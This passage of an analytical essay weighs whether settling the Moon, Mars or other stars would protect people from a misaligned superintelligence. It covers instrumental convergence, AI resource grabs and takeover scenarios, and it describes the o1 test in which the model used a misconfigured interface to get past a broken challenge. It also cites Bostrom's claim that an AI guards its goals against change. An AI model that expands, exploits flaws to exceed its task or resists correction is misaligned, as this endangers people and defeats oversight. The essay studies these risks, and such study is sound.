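Omohundro extends the argument to space. Most resources are there, so such a system would have a reason to explore and to reach each region first so that nobody else could use it. If others already held the resources, it would have a reason to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the argument more general. He first argues that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources and continuing to exist are two such aims. Bostrom dislikes calling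 them "drives" because the word suggests an urge, and people can do things for instrumental reasons, such as filing tax returns, without having a drive to do them.

Bostrom argues that an AI would have reason to expand without limit, mostly because expansion would take little effort. Once self-replicating probes exist, an AI could gradually colonise much of the observable universe after one successful launch, so even resources of marginal value would be worth collecting. He thinks this holds even for an AI that cares only about its home planet. It could use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways to run the planet, or to add to its defences. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had really made 32, as long as checking did not require giving up anything it cared about.

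A modest goal is therefore not enough to stop an AI from expanding. The AI would also have to dislike expansion, or stop caring about results before expansion could bring any. If it cared only about the next ten years, it might still find Mars useful. But a probe sent to Proxima Centauri at half the speed of light would take over eight years to arrive, and anything it sent back would take at least another four.

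Ordinary impatience would protect settlers much less. Suppose an AI values anything 20% less for each year it has to wait, and is considering a star like the sun ten light-years away. A probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take 100 years to get there, and building solar collectors might take another 30. Energy from the star would then be worth about a four-trillionth as much to the AI as energy today. However, a 30-gram replicator weighs just under 400 grams at launch with its braking fuel. Allowing for losses in the coilgun, launching it at that speed takes only about four days' output from a one-gigawatt power station. Even after the discount, the star would supply energy worth that much to the AI in about four seconds. Bostrom points out that impatience wouldn't halt the expansion later either, because the AI would discount the resources needed for a future launch as well as what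 the launch would bring.

Gallow criticises the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires as they are, but he does not think the agent is more likely than not to acquire resources. One reader objected that none of his models includes an action like acquiring resources, which an agent does to be better placed for later choices.

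Even if most misaligned AIs stayed at home, any that did not would endanger settlements. Redwood Research notes that if several AIs held power and only some wanted rapid industrial growth, the growth would still happen unless the others agreed to prevent it or fought the AIs that wanted it. AI companies also have little use for an unambitious AI. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, because that could take the least effort.

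Yudkowsky cites a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model as evidence that training produces tenacity. The program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured interface on the machine running the test, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy reveal the answer. The episode is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but it is little evidence of whether a later system would want other stars.

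### What an indifferent AI would take

A superintelligence would want little that a town on Mars has, but it might very much want the sunlight and ground that the town depends on. Computers need matter and energy, and *On Eating the Sun* points out that the sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An AI that surrounded the sun with collectors could block sunlight to Earth, Mars and every solar-powered habitat at once. Settlers with nuclear reactors might survive without sunlight, but the AI could also use the ground beneath them as raw material. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for launching probes begins by dismantling Mercury, which would kill anyone living there.

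Settlers could also build a competing AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this argument about people on Earth in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than protecting all its infrastructure from whatever they built next. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, adds that an AI would prefer to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, since each would claim some of the resources.

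A few families in a dome would pose no such threat. A city with chip factories might, and a settlement with a superintelligence for defence would. The AI would also have a reason to hurry. The matter in a remote comet will still be there in ten thousand years, but by then a growing settlement could have sent probes to stars the AI wanted.

### Reasons to leave settlers alone

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Redwood Research similarly estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. As a rough check, by Ord's figures three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable each year, so a year's delay would lose the AI about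 one in seven billion of them.

Sparing a settlement could take a smaller share of an AI's resources than sparing Earth. Yudkowsky calculates that if an AI left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth's sunlight, it would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's output. A gap for Mars would take about an eighth of that. A Mars city running on ten gigawatts would need only one part in 38 quadrillion, and an AI that held the whole Milky Way could leave a colony a star by giving up one in 250 billion.

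Christiano argues that when so small a share of resources is at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as preserving nature or treating fictional characters well. He also thinks an AI could protect itself from humans with very few resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, suggests that it could assign several superintelligent police to every person without using many resources. Soares still thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring clever opponents who were trying to evade the monitoring.

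Shulman adds that an AI might keep humans alive for trade or science, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would respond to their deaths. For example, if it later met aliens, they might pay for living humans or judge it by how it had treated weaker neighbours. Bostrom mentions the possibility that a superintelligence might suspect it was in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and that its behaviour might then depend on what it thought the simulation was for.

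These reasons would not protect every settlement equally. An AI that wanted humans for study or for sale might need only a sample, which it could keep on Earth. A settlement light-years away would also be a poor trading partner, because each order and delivery would take years.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI would still give up some energy by letting sunlight reach Earth, even if the amount is small. The businessman Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, and Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 of that. Arnault could easily give a particular stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. In the same way, an AI would need some reason to leave a gap in its solar collectors, and the size of the solar system isn't a reason.

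He also rejects the idea that people could buy their sunlight through trade. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In his example, each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and specialising cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that humans would produce more with their sunlight than a superintelligence could. People sent horses to glue factories once cars had replaced them, because the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

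Yudkowsky's point is sound against anyone who argues that an AI would spare a civilisation merely because it would lose little by doing so. Christiano objects that complete indifference is unlikely, since there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Soares accepts that his post covers only an utterly indifferent AI. But he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, and that an AI which cared about something rather like humans might replace them with a version it preferred.

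In its notes, Redwood Research estimates a chance of perhaps 85% that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about 70% that this motivation would both exist and be enough to save people from industrial expansion. A commenter on those notes puts the chance that an AI would care at all at no more than 10 to 15%. Neither has data to support these estimates, and the wide gap between them is a reason not to rely on either.

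A slight preference for human survival might also not be enough to protect people if AIs compete with each other. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs, because an AI that grew a few days faster than its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything. Settlers would be in the way if they lived on a world that several AIs wanted to mine.

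### The islanders and the colony on Pluto

In the discussion of *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall says an AI would need "a strange set of motives" to hunt down hermit settlements elsewhere in the solar system. In reply, titotal compared a colony on Pluto with the isolated people of North Sentinel Island, arguing that most reasons for killing the islanders would also be reasons for going to Pluto.

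An AI willing to spare some humans could spare some on Earth, and humanity would then survive without any settlements, which weakens the case for settling space. As far as motive is concerned, settlements prevent extinction only if the AI would kill everyone on Earth but leave at least one settlement alone. How likely that is depends on why it would kill people on Earth.

| Why people on Earth die | Settlement in the solar system | Settlement around another star |
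|---|---|---|
| The AI wants humans dead | It pursues them | It pursues them, but takes longer |
| It takes the matter and energy they live on | Same danger, possibly sooner than on Earth | Same danger, years to many millennia later |
| Its industry ruins the air and oceans | Sealed habitats survive until it wants their material | Safe until its expansion arrives |
| Killing them helps it win or keep power | Safe if too weak to interfere | Safe unless it might build a rival |

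If the AI wants raw material, titotal's comparison understates the danger to Pluto. North Sentinel is a small forested island, while Pluto is a whole world with weak gravity. Pulling Pluto apart would take as much energy as the sun puts out in about 15 seconds, compared with about a week for Earth. Within the solar system, an AI would probably choose which worlds to take first more by how easily it could mine them than by how far they were from Earth.

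The comparison is weaker if people die from industrial side effects. Christiano considers the ruin of Earth's climate by rapid industrialisation a more plausible danger than a shell around the sun. The islanders depend on Earth's atmosphere, but settlers on Mars would already live in sealed habitats. They could survive the boiling of Earth's oceans, and if the AI had no use for Mars, they might survive indefinitely.

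Distance could also protect settlers if the AI killed people in order to take over. For example, it might release a pandemic on Earth to weaken resistance but ignore settlers too far away to interfere. Redwood Research gives a 5% chance of extinction from the takeover itself, assuming that industrial expansion does not cause it, compared with 15% from industrial expansion and 4% from an active wish to kill. On those guesses, less than a fifth of the extinction risk comes from killing to take over, which might spare distant settlements. The figures count only extinction within 300 years of a takeover, so they don't cover a slow advance across the galaxy.

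Settlers are also more likely targets than the islanders, who have no industry and are not going to build a superintelligence. A settlement with the technology to survive without Earth might build one, which gives even an indifferent AI a reason to come. An AI on Earth would find it hard to supervise the settlement from a distance. Any guard it posted at Proxima Centauri would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth. The AI could station a copy of itself there, or destroy the settlement's chip factories and spare the people, but it would have to send machines in either case. If the settlers had cut off contact for their own protection, the AI would also have no easy way to learn what they were building.

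A small hidden group might do better. The sun has several thousand trillion times the mass of a comet ten kilometres wide. An AI that took the easiest material first would reach people living inside such a comet very late, and might never consider the comet worth collecting. Hiding should therefore work much better against an indifferent AI than a hostile one, unless the indifferent AI feared what the hidden group might build.

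For settlements around other stars, delay is valuable in itself. If an AI expanded at half the speed of light, a colony 1,000 light-years away would have 2,000 years, or about 80 generations, before the AI arrived. But settlers could not count on its goals changing on the way. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

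### Whether being spared is security

If an AI left one human settlement its star but took the rest of the galaxy, that would still be an existential catastrophe, though far better than extinction. A star like the sun could supply about 38 billion trillion people with ten kilowatts each, far more people than have ever lived.

Shulman argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thinks that if humanity is more likely to keep a small share of the universe, it would be misleading to tell people that they will almost certainly die. Soares suspects that people would care more about the rest of the universe if they thought it through.

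Life in such a settlement might not feel like captivity. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares it to living under the laws of physics, which people always obey without having their will coerced. Weaker minds could likewise keep making their own decisions in a world that a superintelligence had arranged. That is plausible for everyday life, but the settlers would still have no say over whether the arrangement continued.

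How long the AI continued to spare people would depend on its reason for doing so. Bostrom warns that an AI which cooperates for instrumental reasons would turn on people as soon as it expected to achieve more by destroying them. If it kept humans for research, for example, they would be in danger once it had learned enough. If the AI valued human survival for its own sake, it should spare them for much longer, because it would protect that goal along with its others.

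A settlement with strong defences would depend less on the AI's goodwill. To deter an indifferent AI, it would only have to make an attack take more resources than were worth using to capture its star and remove any threat it posed. Settlers who controlled a star's full output and had no wish to expand might be able to do this. A hostile AI would not weigh an attack this way, and would stop only if it could not win.

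## AI catastrophes that might stop at one planet, and which comes first

The argument so far has assumed an AI that can seize Earth, keep an industry running afterwards and send machines to other stars. A much weaker AI, or people using one, could still do terrible damage. Distance protects settlers far better against these disasters, because most of them could not easily spread through space.

| Disaster on Earth | What could reach a self-sufficient settlement | How soon | Could the settlement outlast it? |
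|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic engineered with AI help | An infected traveller or contaminated cargo | 2 days to the Moon, 6 months to Mars | Yes, if it keeps the infection out |
| War that AI starts or worsens | Sabotage by signal, possibly missiles | Seconds or minutes for signals, days or months for missiles | Probably, unless one side attacks it |
| Takeover by an AI that then breaks down | Hostile signals and whatever the AI can still launch | The same as for a war | Yes, if it can hold out longer than the AI |
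| Gradual loss of human control | Software, contracts and the habit of relying on AI | Over years, through ordinary trade | Only if its people keep making their own decisions |

A virus can cross space only on a ship, so its spread depends on the flight timetable. Suppose a pathogen spreads on Earth for a month before anyone notices, one traveller in a thousand carries it, and a ship with 100 passengers leaves for the Moon every ten days. Three ships would leave in that month, and the chance that at least one passenger was a carrier would be about 26%. Ships for Mars can leave only every 26 months. If they all leave within a single month, the chance that it overlaps with the month of unnoticed spread is only about one in 13. The passengers then spend half a year in flight, which is long enough for most infections to show.

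Somebody designing a pathogen could give it a longer silent period, like HIV's, or hide it in cargo. Settlers would need to quarantine new arrivals in separate habitats, because an infection could spread quickly among people who share recycled air. But once they heard of an outbreak by radio, they could turn ships away. If everyone on Earth died, the settlers might eventually be able to return, because the air would still be breathable and a virus that lived only in humans would have died out. A virus that also infected animals might survive.

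Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, expects rival groups to turn AI into a weapon well before it becomes superintelligent. He warns that its speed could escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into global nuclear war. The fallout and cold would stay on Earth, and the missiles that countries now aim at each other cannot reach Mars. But a settlement there would lose its supplies from Earth, and if it belonged to one side, the other might attack its computers by radio. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors on Earth as well, so a settlement might do more to help civilisation recover than to prevent extinction.

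An AI could also take control of Earth and then fail to keep itself running. Its computers would need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, which depend on human workers today. If it killed those workers before robots could do their jobs, power stations would probably begin to fail within weeks, and the remaining chips would wear out over years or decades. While it lasted, it could still send hostile messages to settlers, but it would need working launch pads, fuel plants and factories to launch spacecraft. Settlers who later returned to salvage Earth's computers would have to avoid restarting it.

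A competent planner would avoid this by waiting until its robots could run everything. The scenario therefore requires an AI that is better at seizing power than at planning, or one that acts early because its makers are about to replace it. It is rather a special case, but people under pressure often act too soon, and an AI might too.

Humans could lose control to AI gradually, without an attack. Companies, governments and armies would hand over more and more decisions because AI systems decide faster or better, until people could no longer take those decisions back. A settlement would import this process with its software, and might hand over more than Earth does, since its few thousand people would depend on AI for expertise they lacked. According to NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?*, SpaceX's planned lunar city will reportedly use xAI technology to develop robots that build infrastructure with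 minimal human intervention. Settlers who relied on such machines from the first day would have no earlier way of working to go back to. They would also have no obvious moment to cut the link to Earth. Being self-sufficient in supplies would not protect them from losing control of their decisions.

### Garrett's explanation for the empty sky

Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes that AI disasters explain why nobody has detected alien technology. His paper in Acta Astronautica builds on the idea of a "great filter", a barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a civilisation detectable across space. He assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and develop AI early in their history.

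His argument depends on AI advancing faster than spaceflight. AI progress relies largely on data and computation, and AI systems may come to improve themselves, while spaceflight is constrained by limited energy, the strength of materials and a hostile environment. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or possibly centuries. Most civilisations would therefore face dangerous AI while they still lived on one planet, and would collapse after only 100 to 200 years of sending out radio signals, which humans have been doing for about 130 years.

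He tests this lifetime with the Drake equation, a standard way to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending radio signals at any one time. In simplified form, it is

*N* = (suitable planets formed per year) × (fraction that produce a technical civilisation) × *L*

where *L* is how long such a civilisation keeps transmitting. Garrett puts the first factor at about 0.1 and takes an optimistic 0.1 for the second, so *N* is about 0.01*L*. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations at a time, and it would not be surprising that astronomers had missed them.

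The match is weak evidence that AI is responsible. Garrett acknowledges that biologists prefer values for the second factor that are many orders of magnitude smaller. If that factor were one in a million, civilisations could last a million years and *N* would still be only 0.1. If his optimistic value is right, the filter has to stop nearly every civilisation, because even one in a thousand surviving for a million years would raise the average lifetime above 1,000 years and *N* to about 11.

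Garrett recommends strict regulation of AI and settling other planets. He expects the regulation to be very difficult and perhaps impossible. He argues that if people lived on several widely separated worlds, a misaligned AI might destroy one while the others survived and learned from the failure. He adds that some outposts could be isolated places to test AI.

This assumes that the AI would stay on the planet it had destroyed, and Garrett does not explain why it would. He himself says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. If AI killed its makers and then spread, the sky might be full of machines instead of people. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that once a civilisation has AI and self-running industry, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least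 quiet probes or archives. Astronomers might not notice quiet probes, but settlers in their path could still be in danger.

In his conclusion, Garrett refers to calamities that end both a biological civilisation and the machines that might have replaced it. The nuclear war he describes could do this, and so could an AI takeover that broke down. Either would leave the sky silent and give distant settlements a good chance of survival. He also describes a superintelligence that kills its makers with an engineered virus. If it kept operating afterwards, it could send machines after the settlers, which would make settling other planets much less of a remedy.

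### What self-sufficiency demands

A settlement that still needs Earth lasts only as long as its scarcest essential supply. If *Sᵢ* is its stock of some item and *uᵢ* is the amount it uses each year and cannot replace, it can survive for about

*T* = min(*Sᵢ*/*uᵢ*)

years, taking the smallest result across all the essential items. A base with food for fifty years and air filters for two will last two years unless somebody invents a new filter. Such an outpost dies with Earth even if the disaster itself never comes near it.

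A Mars base would have to keep more than two years of supplies anyway, because of the gap between launch windows. A Moon base that expected a ship every ten days would have much less reason to, unless somebody paid for a reserve as insurance. The same formula applies to an AI that has killed the workers it depended on. The settlers would outlast the AI if its most critical spare part ran out in five years and theirs ran out in ten.

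Estimates of how many people a colony needs vary widely. Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars* describes a simulation in which 22 settlers were enough. But the settlers received regular supplies from Earth, the simulation covered only 28 years, and it counted a colony as a success if ten people were still alive at the end. Jean-Marc Salotti, an astronautics researcher in Bordeaux whose own minimum was 110, told Live Science that 22 people could not sustain an autonomous colony.

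Salotti reached that figure by comparing the hours of work needed to survive on Mars with the hours the settlers have. People in a larger group can share a habitat or a water plant, so the work per person falls as the group grows. At 110 people there is just enough time for everything, with about half of it going to child-rearing, health care and other social activities. This is a rough minimum, and a community of that size could still collapse after a bad accident or a violent quarrel. The Moon might need more people because its nights last two weeks, so crops could require artificial light and much more energy. The million inhabitants in Musk's pay condition are about 9,000 times Salotti's minimum.

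A group of 110 could not make modern computer chips. The most advanced chip factories cost more than ten billion dollars each, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. But a water pump can run on a very simple chip, and a million such chips at one gram each weigh a tonne. If 10,000 settlers each wore out one chip a year, a tonne would last a century, provided the chips still worked after so long in storage. Stockpiles could therefore keep basic machinery going while the population grew large enough to make its own electronics.

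Medicines are harder to stockpile because many expire within a few years. Settlers with type 1 diabetes would need a local supply of insulin, for example. Microbes can produce it in small tanks, but the settlement would also need purification equipment and people who knew how to use it. A population could survive without treating every illness, as people did for most of history, but it would need children. Nobody has had a baby off Earth, and nobody knows whether pregnancy and childhood would go normally in Martian gravity, which is 38% as strong as Earth's.

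### Forecasts for advanced AI

Some of the detailed forecasts of the fastest AI progress come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, two of its forecasters gave mid-2028 and mid-2030 as their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, according to the group, another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder arriving by January 2030 at 60%.

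The group brought its forecasts forward sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that stage, a company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

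Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the estimate. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it properly. The most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's earlier models had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. That is a reason to take the change seriously, but also to doubt how well anyone can model this.

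Others who worry about AI are more cautious about the date. In his blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. According to Mother Jones, the consensus even among those who fear extreme risks is a timeline of a few years, not a few months.

Advanced AI could also arrive more slowly. In August, Halstead's forecast for the AI Futures Project gave a 20% chance that even an automated coder would not exist by January 2035, although he has since taken part in the November forecast. An automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily be able to conquer other planets, and an AI with that ability might take even longer to develop.

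### What SpaceX has said and done

In February 2026, Musk estimated that a city on the Moon would take under ten years and one on Mars more than twenty, which would mean a lunar city before 2036 and a Martian one after 2046. AFP's *SpaceX shifts focus from Mars to Moon, Musk says* (2026) reports that he intends to start building on Mars in about five to seven years. According to the same article, he said in 2011 that astronauts would reach Mars in ten years at best and 15 to 20 at worst, and in 2016 that passengers might leave as soon as 2024.

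In May 2025, Musk was still aiming to land an empty Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, on Mars by late 2026, according to CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead*. After he shifted his focus to the Moon, NDTV reported a target of March 2027 for landing a Starship there without a crew. A SpaceX investor told CNN that operations on the Moon would bring in revenue sooner.

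Musk expanded the plans again in July, outlining self-sustaining settlements on the Moon and Mars that would begin with shipments of construction materials (dpa-AFX, *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots*, 2026). *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that he hoped to carry up to tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years. Musk admitted that this number was rather outrageous, given that only about a dozen people had ever been to the Moon.

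Starship has reached orbit, but Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, notes that it still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can carry out full missions to the Moon or Mars. In November 2026 the launch tower caught the returning ship for the first time, though the booster was lost, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026).

SpaceX may put a lot of AI in orbit before it settles anyone on another world. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that the chip maker NVIDIA has unveiled a computing platform for SpaceX's Starmind AI satellites. According to Tesla Mag, American regulators are studying the effects of up to 100 Starship launches a year from the company's base in Texas. More frequent launches should make it cheaper to send people and supplies to a settlement. But a misaligned AI would also have more rockets to use, and the satellites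 would give it more computers that nobody on the ground could reach.

### Which comes first

If the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, AI that outperforms the best human researchers could arrive almost a decade before the latest date Musk forecasts for a city on the Moon. Even then, the city might still depend on Earth, since a settlement can grow for a long time while importing its chips and medicines.

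Garrett's timescale of a few decades for superintelligence leaves more time to settle Mars. If superintelligence arrived thirty years after his 2024 paper, in about 2054, a self-sufficient Mars city finished soon after 2046 would come first by several years. But Musk's dates for Mars have slipped before, and a settlement that took a century, which is well within Garrett's range, would come much too late.

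AI could speed up the work, and Garrett expects it to be an important tool for settling space. But the most helpful systems would probably be the powerful ones that settlers wanted protection from. Even if these systems could design a better factory in an afternoon, the parts would still have to wait for a launch window and then travel for six months to reach Mars.

If a misaligned superintelligence arrives before any settlement can survive without Earth, settling space cannot protect humanity from it, because everyone will still live on Earth or depend on it. If it arrives later, a self-sufficient settlement could protect people in the meantime against an engineered pandemic, a war or a takeover that breaks down. For example, a settlement that became self-sufficient in 2060 would provide 20 years of protection if superintelligence arrived in 2080, and none if it arrived in 2050. Once superintelligence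 arrived, the settlement's safety from it would depend on whether the AI could reach and defeat the settlement, and whether it had a reason to try.

The lesser disasters might also happen before there is a settlement. In November Paul Christiano said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow so soon an outlier. But even a disaster ten years from now would probably come before there is a self-sufficient city on Mars.

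Delaying superintelligence by ten years would lengthen the period of protection as much as completing the settlement ten years sooner. The delay would also give researchers more time to make AI safe, which would help people on Earth as well as the settlers. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, mainly because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

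## Whether more settlements mean more places to build a dangerous AI

A settlement advanced enough to survive without Earth might also be able to build a superintelligence, and could lose control of it just as Earth could. If a misaligned AI on any one world could destroy all the others, each new world would be another place where people might build one. The floor formula held the shared risk *c* constant however many worlds people settled. But if *c* grows with the number of worlds, settling space could eventually make extinction more likely.

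### Stone's cumulative argument

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) defines a galaxy-wide risk as anything that could ruin the long-term prospects of a spacefaring civilisation of any size, even if scattered survivors remained. It takes up the novelist Charlie Stross's observation that only one colony among many would have to release hostile self-replicating probes, so a large, scattered population might be a disadvantage.

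Suppose each star system has a chance *g* per century of starting such an event. With *N* systems over *T* centuries, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *g*)ᴺᵀ

This probability approaches 100% as either number grows. If *g* is one in a billion, a single system would start such an event about once every 100 billion years. A galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would average one a year, and a single event would be enough to destroy the civilisation.

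Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering across the galaxy, but that given enough time and enough actors, motives hardly matter. With a misaligned AI, no person has to want the disaster. He adds that superintelligence might remain a danger even after someone solves alignment. The solution could be sent between stars as a message, but people on other worlds would have to trust and use it.

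He gives his "best guesses" for ten candidate risks. He is certain that superintelligence and self-replicating machines are both possible, and he puts the chance that superintelligence could end a galactic civilisation at 80% and the chance that self-replicating machines could at 75%. He gives most of the speculative physics on the list a 10% chance of being possible.

Stone's guess of 80% is high, since four equally likely premises about reach, victory, escape and motive would each need to be about 95% likely for all of them to hold 80% of the time. He had in mind an AI with more resources than one star system could supply, which makes the premises about reach, victory and escape easier to accept, but not the one about motive. His guess also relied on attack beating defence at the limit of technology, a view he has since largely abandoned.

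If his ten pairs of guesses are treated as independent, they imply a better than 99% chance that at least one of the risks is both possible and fatal to a galactic civilisation. In his sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), he puts the chance that such risks are real at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". The four that worry him most in the sequel are vacuum decay, faster-than-light travel, self-replicating spacecraft, and ideas so contagious and harmful that they could topple civilisations. He includes superintelligence in that list only as something that might control the spacecraft.

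The lower range also limits the cumulative argument. Disaster becomes nearly certain over time only if galaxy-wide risks are real. If there is a 30% chance that they are real, the chance that one ever destroys civilisation is at most 30%, however many worlds people settle. Stone said in a discussion of his first post that the "probably" in its title meant just over 50%.

### Ord's model

In a comment on that post, Toby Ord wrote that he had long expected people to want a common constitution for all settlements that banned attacks and the weapons needed for them. He had not noticed that the risk of accidents would multiply even if every world obeyed it. A galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total at 1% per century, each system would have to reduce its own risk to one in ten trillion per century.

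Ord considers this argument more robust and easier to analyse than arguments about war in space. Phil Torres made one of those arguments and, according to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), concluded that every second of delay in colonising space was immensely desirable. Ord's model supports a more limited conclusion, because the first few settlements in the model make humanity much safer.

In each century of the model, every planet has a chance *p* of destroying itself and a chance *g* of destroying everyone. If any planets survive, their people resettle the others before the next century begins. The chance of losing all *n* planets in a century is

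1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ(1 − *pⁿ*)

When both kinds of risk are small, this is approximately *pⁿ* + *ng*. As people add planets, the first term shrinks and the second grows.

Ord sets *p* at 10% and *g* at one in a million. One planet then has a risk of about 10% per century, and two have about 1%. With six, the risk is seven in a million, of which one comes from six separate disasters and six from a galaxy-wide one. A seventh planet cuts the risk from separate disasters to 0.1 in a million but raises the galaxy-wide risk to seven in a million, so the total rises slightly, to 7.1 in a million. With a million planets, the exact formula gives about 63% per century.

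To find the safest number in general, treat *n* as if it could take any value. Adding planets lowers *pⁿ* at a rate of *pⁿ* ln(1/*p*) and raises *ng* at a rate of *g*. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, so that *pⁿ* = *g*/ln(1/*p*), which gives

*n* = ln(ln(1/*p*)/*g*)/ln(1/*p*)

Ord's figures give 6.4, and the best whole number is six. If *g* is one in 1,000 instead, the formula gives 3.4 and the best whole number is three. *p* is 10% throughout the table.

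| Chance per century that a given world destroys all | Safest number of worlds | Total risk at that number | Most worlds that are still safer than one | Worlds at which the risk reaches about 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 6 | 7 in a million | about 105,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.4% | 106 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 3% | 11 | 100 |

A rate of one in 1,000 is not extreme for AI. A world would reach it if it had a 1% chance per century of losing control of a superintelligence and one in ten such takeovers destroyed every other world.

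The safest number of worlds changes slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *g*. With *p* at 10%, making *g* ten times smaller adds only one world. The number beyond which people would have been safer with one world changes far more, from 11 to about 105,000. Earth, the Moon and Mars would make three, which is far safer than one at every rate in the table. The model therefore gives no reason to oppose the settlements people are now planning, but a strong reason to worry about thousands or millions of independent ones.

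That conclusion depends on most disasters staying on one planet. A second world reduces the total risk only if *g* is less than *p*/(1 + *p*), or about 9% when *p* is 10%. If each world instead had a 0.1% chance per century of a disaster that destroyed only that world (*p*) and a 0.2% chance of one that destroyed every world (*g*), adding a second world would raise the total risk from about 0.3% to about 0.4%. An AI takeover that collapsed before leaving its home planet would count towards *p*, and one that spread would count towards *g*. The case for a second world therefore weakens as more of humanity's risk comes from AI that spreads.

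Ord calls his model overly simple and his numbers arbitrary. The model assumes that survivors always restore the lost worlds, which is very optimistic, especially if an AI still occupies those worlds. Without restoration, six worlds that each had a 10% chance of dying per century would all be gone after about 2,400 years on average. With restoration, they would last about 14 million years on Ord's figures.

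The model also keeps the risks constant from century to century. People might learn to build AI more safely, so that *g* fell over time. If it started at 1% and halved every century, the total risk from a single world would stay below 2% forever. But if the number of worlds also doubled every century, the galaxy-wide risk would stay at about 1% per century. Ord concludes that a rapidly growing civilisation would have to reduce its risk with each world it added, as well as with each century that passed.

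He points out that protection against independent disasters takes surprisingly few worlds. A civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely if the number of worlds grows only with the logarithm of time. For example, if *p* stayed at 10%, twelve worlds in the millionth century would have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of all dying separately in that century. A civilisation would not need billions of star systems as backups, though it might have many other reasons to settle them.

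### Whether each world is a separate chance

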